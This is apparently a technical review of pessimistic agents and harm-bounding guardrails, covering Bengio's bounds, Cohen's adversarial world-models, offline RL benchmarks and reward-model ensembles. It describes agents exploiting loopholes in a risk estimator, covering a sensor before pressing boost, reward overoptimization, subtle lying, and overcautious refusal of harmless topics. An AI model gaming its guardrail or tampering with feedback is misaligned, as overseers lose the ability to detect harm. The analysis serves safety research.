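An agent's observations are not independent draws, so for agents Bengio and colleagues use the martingale bound, by which the true theory's posterior weight stays at or above δ times its prior weight forever, with probability at least 1 − δ. It follows that, with at least this probability,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x)\le \max_\tau \frac{w(\tau\mid D)\,h_\tau(x)}{\delta\,w(\tau^*)}$$

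at every time and for every action. The maximum covers all theories, including the true one. For the true theory, the posterior weight divided by δw(τ*) is at least 1, so its term is at least its harm probability.

Bengio and colleagues call this the weak bound. Suppose three theories remain and the agent proposes to open a valve.

| Posterior weight | Harm probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
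| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.0060 |

If the true theory's prior weight was 0.01 and δ is 5%, the guardrail divides the largest product by 0.0005 and gets a bound of 12. This is uninformative because no probability is above 1. The first theory's product alone would give a bound of 1.8, although the risk under that theory is one in a thousand. To get the bound below 10%, every product would have to be below 0.00005, so the risk under even the leading theory would have to be below about 1 in 18,000.

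The strong bound uses the plausible set that the α rule selects. If α is less than δw(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$h_{\tau^*}(x)\le \max_{\tau\ \text{in the plausible set}} h_\tau(x)$$

at every time and for every action, because the true theory never leaves the set. The posterior weights decide which theories are in the set but don't multiply or divide their harm probabilities, so this bound never exceeds 1. The table compares the two bounds for the valve, with α just below its limit.

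| Prior weight of the true theory | Weak bound | Strong bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

In the second row, α can be as high as 0.024, which removes the most alarming theory. The average harm probability is 0.0085 in both rows.

Both bounds require a countable class of theories and positive prior weight on the true one, but they allow dependent data and duplicate theories. The designer must also estimate a lower bound on the true theory's prior weight. Because the bounds hold for all actions at once, an agent can propose a million actions without weakening them, if the guardrail calculates everything exactly.

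### Harm as something the theories predict

The agent that is pessimistic about reward has no variable for harm. It avoids an unprecedented event because some plausible world-model predicts zero reward afterwards. A guardrail needs theories that predict harm itself, so it also needs a way to connect the harm variable to the world.

Bounding the probability of harm doesn't require a written definition of harm. The data might include reports of harm, so that theories fitted to the data capture what tends to cause it. Designers might describe harm in ordinary language and spread the posterior over possible interpretations. Or a language model might judge how harmful each predicted outcome would be. If a theory gives a 20% chance that half the town loses water, and the language model gives that outcome a 0.9 probability of counting as harm and every other outcome 0.01, the harm probability is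 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.188. Bengio and colleagues leave building a process that produces information about harm to future work. This is a large omission, since the guarantee can be no more reliable than that information.

In return, the class doesn't need a copy of the true world that stops giving reward, because if *boost* is dangerous, the true theory already predicts the harm. For a 1% failure chance and a true theory with a prior weight of 0.001, α must be below 10⁻⁵. In the earlier example with the same numbers, the reward-pessimistic agent needed 1 − β to be 10⁻⁷ because the event model's relative prior weight, c_E, was 0.01. The guardrail also covers the second burst, not just the first, and poisoned water that leaves the reward unchanged.

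Some of this gain may be lost because the true theory must now include a correct account of harm, and a complicated account lowers the theory's prior weight. Examples of harm can raise this weight before the agent starts, whereas ordinary experience cannot raise c_E.

### Ten arms that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested several guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random selection from ten possible features, which the agent can see. A random subset of the ten features counts towards reward, but the agent isn't told which ones. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that count, and each pull adds normally distributed noise with a variance of 1. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible subsets as equally likely and updates its beliefs after each pull. It chooses arms partly at random but favours those with higher expected rewards.

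An episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but it ends early if a single reward exceeds a limit, which makes the machine explode. The limit is roughly the average reward of the best arm, about 4. With a limit of exactly 4, the machine explodes on about 2% of pulls of an arm that averages 2, 16% for an arm that averages 3, and half for an arm that averages 4. The most rewarding arms are therefore the most dangerous, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

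The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail at several values of C. If a guardrail rejected every arm, the episode ended.

| Guardrail | Harm probability compared with C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Under the true list | Almost no explosions at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Averaging | Weighted average over all lists | No explosions at low C, frequent at higher C, and usually less reward than cheating |
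| Strong bound, α near 0 | Highest in the plausible set | Few explosions and little reward, even at higher C |
| Strong bound, α near 1 | Highest in the plausible set | Frequent explosions, with more reward up to a point |
| Independent-data rule | Under the list with the largest product | About as cautious as the strong bound with low α |

At C = 0.1 and high α, explosions came early enough to reduce the reward as well. At moderate α, the strong bound did about as well as averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, sometimes the reverse. The cheating guardrail's explosions at C = 0.1 came from small risks adding up over 25 pulls.

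A low α reduces reward so much because it often makes the guardrail reject every arm. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, and the theorem's guarantee applies only when α is below that. With α that low, every list is plausible at the first pull, including the one on which all ten features count. At C = 0.1, the guardrail therefore rejects every arm with three or more features. In about 57% of episodes, all ten arms have at least three, so the episode ends before the first pull.

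With averaging, this happens in fewer than 1% of episodes, because the guardrail allows arms with up to four features. A four-feature arm has an average risk of 8%, but under one list in sixteen, all four features count and the risk is 50%. If that list is the true one, averaging leads to the same mistake as the committee's vote.

The strong bound's guardrail can relax as evidence accumulates. If pulls of a two-feature arm show that only one of its features counts, a three-feature arm that includes both can average at most 2, so it becomes acceptable. But the evidence can come only from arms the guardrail allows.

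The researchers also let an agent pull arms at random, with no rejections or explosions, to see how often the strong bound's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. The high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an error matters less.

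Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the experiments as toy settings where exact Bayesian calculation is possible. The experiments support the warning that guaranteeing safety can mean losing most of the reward, but they don't show that the strong bound is a better practical choice than averaging.

### When the record of harm fails

A guardrail that learns from reports of harm may learn to predict the reports instead of the harm. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in this respect. In the pump example, the harm variable is 1 under one theory when the pipe bursts, and under the other when a sensor reports a burst. While the sensor works, both theories predict the same data, so more correct reports don't change the ratio of their weights.

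Suppose the burst theory has weight 0.1 and the sensor theory 0.9, and the agent proposes to cover the sensor and press *boost*. The probability of harm is 90% under the burst theory and 0 under the sensor theory. The weighted average is 9%, so the action passes if the guardrail uses the average with C = 10%. If both theories are in the plausible set, the strong bound is 90% and the guardrail rejects the action.

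As α goes to 0, the probability that both theories stay in the set until the recording first fails approaches 1. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the guardrail could prevent the first act of tampering, if the burst theory also counts tampering as harm. Otherwise, the agent could cover the sensor in one step without bursting anything, and press *boost* in a later step.

After the sensor fails, the data support the wrong theory. If the burst theory gave a report a 90% probability and none arrives, its weight falls by a factor of ten relative to the sensor theory. After two unreported bursts, it has fallen by a factor of a hundred. The sensor theory is now the one that correctly describes the data, so the theorem limits only the probability of *reported* harm. The same happens if the sensor breaks by itself.

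### Errors in the estimated weights

A practical guardrail would have to estimate the posterior, probably with a neural network. The strong bound is sensitive to small errors in this estimate because a theory is either in the plausible set or out of it. In the valve example, suppose α is 0.019. The most alarming theory has a weight of 0.02, so it is in the set and the bound is 30%. If the network estimates its weight at 0.018, the theory drops out and the bound falls to 2%. The same error changes the average by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

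An agent that searches for high reward may also find these errors. Bengio and colleagues leave open how a designer can ensure that the agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. Suppose a guardrail wrongly approves one dangerous action in 10,000. If the errors are independent, an agent that proposes 50,000 different dangerous actions has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one approved.

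*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a margin for error. If the estimate is within 2 percentage points of the correct posterior probability and the limit is 5%, the guardrail should approve only actions with an estimate below 3%. But the paper assumes this accuracy only for most of the questions the system is asked in use, and it leaves deliberately misleading questions outside its scope. The margin therefore does not solve the problem of an agent that looks for loopholes.

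### Scientist AI and the return to averages

The 2026 paper develops Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts the world but does not pursue goals in it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using such a system as a guardrail for other AI systems, including powerful agents. It also notes that the question "how likely is harm if X is true?" is difficult to answer when X is very improbable. The answer is undefined if X has probability 0. If X has a probability of one in a billion, an error of the same size in the joint probability of X and harm can move the answer from 0 to 100%. The proposed guardrail can therefore reject questions whose premise is too improbable.

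In the 2026 design, the guardrail uses the probability of harm averaged over the posterior instead of the highest one in a plausible set. It withholds an answer if releasing it, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a set limit or more. A rise in the probability of harm from 1% to 2% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while a rise from 40% to 41% adds only 0.04. With a limit of 0.5, the guardrail withholds the answer in the first case and releases it in the second.

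Applying this comparison to actions helps when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose the pipe has a 95% chance of bursting if nobody acts and a 30% chance if the agent presses *drain*. A fixed 10% threshold blocks *drain*, but the comparison allows it because draining lowers the risk. The comparison would also allow an action with a 90% risk, even if a much safer one were available. The 2026 paper therefore assumes that withholding is the cautious choice and says that other cases need a separate analysis.

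Returning to the average gives up the guarantee about the true theory. The committee's average may again be 9.9% when the true risk is 90%. Bengio and colleagues accept this in the 2026 paper, where they define safety relative to the posterior and leave open whether the posterior reflects the relevant dangers. Their main theorem addresses a different risk, that training produces a predictor whose errors combine to allow harm. The probability of this is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training begins, and the other is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that both the share and the product are small, but they cannot calculate either number directly.

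The 2026 paper also separates the limit on each answer from the limit on all answers together, and it suggests dividing a total risk budget among a fixed number of answers. The strong bound makes this simple. With probability at least 1 − δ, every approved action has a true risk of at most C, so the chance of any harm over T approved actions is at most

$$\delta+TC.$$

For the slot machine, keeping this total to 2% over 25 pulls with δ = 1% requires C = 0.04%. An arm with an average reward of 1 explodes on about 0.13% of pulls, so even a guardrail given the true list would allow only arms with an average reward of 0.

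## Approximations that can be computed, and their results

The slot-machine guardrails could weigh every theory exactly because there were only 1,024 theories. Cohen and Hutter's agent has to weigh every program in its model class and then search for the best plan. The search alone is infeasible even for a small problem. To find an action whose value is within ε of the best, their algorithm scores every possible future of $k=\lceil\log_\gamma\varepsilon\rceil$ steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, k is 459. If the pump has two actions and three possible rewards, each step can go six ways, so there are about 10³⁵⁷ futures to score.

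Cohen and Hutter hope that tractable approximations will preserve their results in practice, and perhaps in theory. Their safety proof depends on one model, which copies the true world but stops giving reward after the feared event. An approximation keeps the guarantee only if that model, or one that serves the same purpose, is still in the plausible set and affects what the agent does.

### Training inside the worst plausible world

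In *safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen proposes replacing both the posterior and the search with training. One learner, the adversary, tries to build a world-model that gives the agent as little reward as possible while still predicting the observations and rewards so far almost as well as the best available model. The agent practises inside this model and then acts in the real world, which supplies more data for the adversary.

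| Ideal design | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Prior weight | Penalty for complicated models |
| Posterior weight | Loss on the data so far, plus that penalty |
| Pessimism level β | How far the adversary's loss may exceed the lowest loss |
| Lowest value across the plausible set | Training the adversary to assign low rewards |
| Search over plans | Training the agent inside the adversary's model |
| Mentor's actions | Training data in which some actions turn out well |

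Cohen leaves the exact form of the loss open. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the data, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the model's prior weight. Their sum is then the negative logarithm of the model's posterior weight, plus a constant that all models share. An adversary that may exceed the lowest sum by L nats can therefore use any model whose posterior weight is at least $e^{-L}$ times the highest posterior weight.

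Until the event E happens, the copy fits the data exactly as well as the true world does. Its extra loss is therefore ln(1/c_E), however much data there is. By the martingale bound, the adversary can use the copy for as long as E has not happened, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

$$L=\ln\frac{1}{\delta\,c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

With the earlier values (δ = 1%, a prior weight of 0.001 and c_E = 0.01), L is about 16 nats.

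This is a limit on the total loss. Engineers often track the average loss per data point instead, but a fixed limit on the average becomes looser as data accumulates. An allowance of 0.001 nats per data point adds up to 1,000 nats after a million points. If the data included 100 safe presses of *boost*, a model that gave each safe outcome a probability of only 1% would add about 460 nats to its loss. The adversary could still use that model, so the agent would never learn that anything was safe.

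With a suitable limit on the total, the copy is in the set, but the agent's training may still miss it because the adversary searches by gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to find the worst model available. The limit also restricts how many disasters a single adversary can predict at once. Suppose that predicting disaster after *boost* uses 10 nats, predicting disaster after *divert* uses another 10, and L is 16. In the ideal design, both actions are worth 0, because each plan is judged by its own worst model. A single adversary can predict only one of these disasters at a time. If the agent trains against the adversary's current model, it can switch to the other action, the adversary can then switch its prediction, and this cycle may repeat indefinitely. To avoid this, the agent has to judge each plan by the model the adversary would choose in response to it. Many training methods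 also produce randomized policies, which the safety proof does not cover.

Cohen's main example is lying. The designer supplies training data in which every lie led to the lowest possible return. The most likely world-model may predict punishment only for lies that people can recognize, but the adversary can choose a model in which every lie gets punished. The agent can try subtle new lies in that model and learn to avoid them. Cohen concludes that novel actions are no longer outside the agent's training distribution, and makes the same argument about tampering with feedback.

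That seems right about the actions, but it is less clear for the observations. If the adversary's world looks different from the real one, the agent's training has not prepared it for what it will see. The adversary also has to extend the idea of a lie to cases the data does not contain, though its training at least pushes its mistakes in the cautious direction. The post reports no experiments, so the closest evidence comes from a related field.

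### Learning from a fixed record

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and results and cannot try anything itself. Researchers use it where experiments are expensive or dangerous, as in health care. A model fitted to the record can predict anything about an action that the record does not contain, so an agent that plans with the model tends to choose the actions whose results it most overestimates.

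Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, analyse a maximin solution. Their learner starts with a class of $|\mathcal{M}|$ models that contains the true one. It keeps every model whose average log-likelihood on the n recorded transitions is within $\bar\zeta$ of the best, where

$$\bar\zeta=c_1\,\frac{\ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}$$

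and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed constants. It then picks the policy with the best worst case over these models.

Multiplying by n gives the allowance on the total log-likelihood, and this allowance does not grow with the amount of data. Apart from the constants, it is ln(|M|/δ), or 18.4 nats for a million models and δ = 1%. The formula for L gives the same expression if the models have equal prior weights and c_E is 1. Both allowances are meant to keep the true model in the set.

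If the true model is in the set, the chosen policy really earns at least its worst-case value. That value is at least as high as the worst-case value of any rival policy. The learner can therefore fall short of a rival only by the amount that pessimism took off the rival's score. This amount is small if the record covers what the rival does. Uehara and Sun prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall against every rival π* at once is at most

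$$\frac{c_3}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi^*}\ln(c_2|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The coefficient $C_{\pi^*}$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all wrong models, of a model's average squared error in the situations the rival would meet to its average squared error on the distribution that produced the record. The coefficient is at most 2 if everything the rival does appears in the record at least half as often as the rival does it. If the rival always presses *boost* and only 1% of the record is *boost*, the coefficient is at most 100. If nobody ever pressed *boost*, it can be infinite, and the theorem then gives no guarantee about how the learner compares with that rival.

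If γ is 0.9, total discounted reward can reach 10. Ignoring constants, the learner then needs about 370,000 transitions to bring the bound down to 1 with a million models when the coefficient is 2, and 18 million when it is 100. Earlier guarantees that assumed only a realizable class required the record to cover every policy, which is a far stronger condition.

The theorem concerns lost reward, but the plausible set behind it also gives some protection against first-time disasters. If the pipe is weak, the true model predicts ruin after *boost* and stays in the set with high probability, so the learner avoids *boost* if a better plan is available. Protection against harms that leave the reward intact again requires the class to contain the copy that stops giving reward, which Uehara and Sun do not assume. If the class does contain it, the likelihood test keeps the copy whenever it keeps the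 true model, because the two fit the record equally well. A complicated event needs no extra allowance beyond the effect of a larger class. As with Epstein and Schneider's test, the drawback is that far-fetched models of harm also enter the set, however low a prior would have ranked them.

### Adversarial models on the benchmarks

Uehara and Sun give no practical way to find the worst model in the set. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, approximate it with neural networks trained on the loss

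$$\lambda V^\pi-\mathbb{E}_{\text{record}}\left[\log \hat T(s',r\mid s,a)\right],$$

where $\hat T$ is the learned model and $V^\pi$ is the value of the agent's current policy inside it. The second term rewards the model for predicting the record. The first rewards it for making the agent do badly, and λ sets the balance. Training alternates between improving the agent and updating the model against it. This is close to Cohen's proposal, except that a fixed weight replaces the limit on the adversary's loss and the record never grows.

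The usual test is D4RL, a set of benchmarks that includes three simulated robots learning to move, each with four records of different quality. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. The table gives averages over these 12 records, calculated from the published results.

| Method | How it handles uncertainty | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| RAMBO with the adversary switched off | Trusts the learned model | 57.9 |
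| RAMBO (2022) | Adversarial model | 68.9 |
| ROMI (2026) | Lowest-valued state near each recorded one | 79.5 |
| NEUBAY (2025) | Average over models | 80.1 |
| VIPO (2025) | Explicit conservatism | 83.6 |

RAMBO had the best score in its original comparison, where the runner-up averaged 64.4. On AntMaze, where a simulated ant must reach a goal in a maze, RAMBO averaged 11, against 63 for the best method that used no model. The comparison with the adversary switched off needs some care, because Rigter and colleagues reported the best of three settings for each record, and one of those settings was λ = 0, which switches the adversary off. When they chose the settings without using the real environment, RAMBO averaged 65.5, so the adversary probably helps.

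It has very little influence on the model, though. Formally, the plausible set doesn't restrict what a model predicts outside the record, so it contains models in which any unrecorded action is disastrous. But in the experiments, λ was either 0.0003 or 0, and the agent practised in runs of only two or five steps. In *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning*, Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested other values on one of the HalfCheetah records. Raising λ from 0 to 0.005 made no clear difference to the agent's estimates of value. At 0.05 the estimates diverged to large negative numbers, and at 0.1 training collapsed. This left almost no usable range of λ for making the agent more pessimistic.

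Qiao and colleagues' own method, ROMI, is easier to control. It trains the model to predict a next state about as bad as the worst state within a distance ξ of the recorded one. Raising ξ from 0.01 to 10 steadily lowered the estimates without a collapse. But the worst case is now a variation on a recorded outcome. If intact pipes always stayed intact in the record, the worst nearby state may be one with slightly lower pressure, and a burst is considered only if ξ is large enough to include it. For actions outside the record, Qiao and colleagues rely on the network to generalize these pessimistic predictions. ROMI therefore gets better scores with a set that may well leave out the model that the safety theorem requires.

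*Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses the danger of two learners continually reacting to each other's changes. It treats the agent as a leader and the world-model as a follower that adapts to the agent's policy, which matches the order of maximin. The method beat a range of others on 12 D4RL tasks with added noise and on three tasks that involved controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. These tests measure robustness to disturbances, not the ability to avoid a disaster that has never happened.

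Researchers now dispute whether such agents should be pessimistic at all. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) considers a slot machine with two arms and a record that contains only pulls of the first, which pays half the time. An agent with a large enough penalty for uncertainty pulls the first arm forever. An agent that averages over its models briefly tries the second arm and keeps pulling it if it pays better, so it loses a little when the second arm is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

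The full method, NEUBAY, trains on an ensemble of 100 learned models and does about as well on D4RL as the leading conservative methods. Adding a small penalty for uncertainty left its average almost unchanged at 80.4, while the largest penalty cut it to 57.4. Results varied widely across datasets. On one Hopper dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54 to 106. On AntMaze, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, against 64.9 for the best other method that learns a model.

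Ni and colleagues make a good case that pessimism is often unnecessary when the aim is a high average score. But a bad pull in their example loses at most a few rewards. If the second arm were *boost* on a weak pipe, the brief trial would end the water supply. The benchmarks have the same limitation, because a simulated robot that falls over gets another episode, so a method can score highest without being any less likely to cause an irreversible accident.

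### When every reward model makes the same mistake

Language models trained on human feedback raise a similar problem. The reward model learns from people's judgements of ordinary answers, but training the language model then pushes it towards unusual answers where the reward model may be wrong. An ensemble of reward models is one approximation of a plausible set that takes little compute. The designer trains several reward models on the same judgements from different random starting points, then gives each answer the lowest of their scores.

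Coste and colleagues tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a larger reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimization means the learned reward keeps rising after real quality has started to fall. Taking the ensemble's lowest score reduced overoptimization and gave better results than a single reward model. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), also found that ensembles helped, and helped more when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. Some exploits survived because all the members made similar errors.

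Suppose each of five reward models has a 10% chance of overrating a confident but false answer. If the errors are independent, the probability that all five overrate it is 1 in 100,000. If the error comes from the shared data, for example because confident answers fooled the human judges, all five overrate it at once and the probability is still 10%. If they score the answer 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.85 and 0.84, the pessimistic score is the lowest, 0.84, and the answer beats an honest one whose lowest score is 0.70. Adding a hundred more models with the same flaw would not help. Methods that penalize disagreement also fail here, because the five scores differ so little.

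The ideal plausible set avoids this by including a dissenting model even if training would never have produced it. An ensemble contains only models that training did produce, and training pulls them all towards the same patterns in the data. Nothing in that process leads any member to treat a novel answer as disastrous. A method designed to lower the reward where the data allow it comes closer to Cohen's adversary. The 2025 work on pessimistic reward models mentioned earlier supports this approach, although its tests covered only ordinary prompts.

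Other researchers apply pessimism when the language model answers, without retraining it. A common method, best-of-N, generates N answers and returns the one that a learned reward model scores highest. As N grows, the reward model is more likely to have overrated the chosen answer. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose an algorithm that accepts or rejects samples to limit how far the result departs from the original model's behaviour, and prove that its performance does not get worse as N grows. The protection depends on how likely the original model is to produce good answers. The algorithm does not use a set of rival reward models, so it can still return an answer that is common, overrated and harmful.

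### Taking the worst case only on chosen questions

A broad set of models makes an agent safer but also makes it plan around unfounded dangers. In *safety cases for pessimism*, Cohen suggests being pessimistic only about certain questions and using ordinary averages for the rest. Given a dataset of truths and lies, the agent could assume the worst case for "Am I telling a lie right now?" and use the average for a question about Tuesday ferries.

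The post applies the same idea to eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed in 2021. An AI system guards a diamond, and a second program, the reporter, has to report whether the system knows the diamond is still there. People label videos of the vault to train the reporter. One reporter that fits the labels translates what the system knows, but another predicts what a person watching the video would think, so it misses any theft that doesn't show on the video. Cohen proposes training several reporters and raising the alarm if any of them reports that the diamond is gone. Alternatively, a single reporter could be trained with a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is there. It would still match the labels, but it would learn to report "gone" where plausible reporters disagree.

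The two reporters are in the same position as the burst theory and the sensor theory in the guardrail example, so the honest one has to be in the set. If its description is 20 bits longer than the misleading one's, the loss limit L has to be at least 14 nats. A better training scheme that makes the misleading reporter's description 15 bits longer lowers that minimum to 3.5 nats. Cohen therefore sees a use for schemes that make misleading reporters more complex without ruling them out, since the designer can then reduce the pessimism and exclude more baseless fears from the set.

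Selective pessimism loses the original theorem's most distinctive feature, that nobody has to name the disaster. An agent that is pessimistic only about whether the water is safe to drink still values *boost* at 0.61 and *normal* at 0.49, so it presses *boost* and risks the pipe. The designer doesn't need to define the chosen harm formally, but does need to think of it in advance and collect examples. The agent can also still have baseless fears about the chosen question. If the dataset contains no true statements about ferries, "every statement about ferries is a lie" fits it perfectly, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will refuse to discuss ferries until someone adds true statements about them.

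Cohen argues that an agent hampered by too much pessimism would at least fail gracefully. This is plausible for a reporter that raises false alarms, but less reassuring for an agent running the pump when only *drain* can save the pipe.
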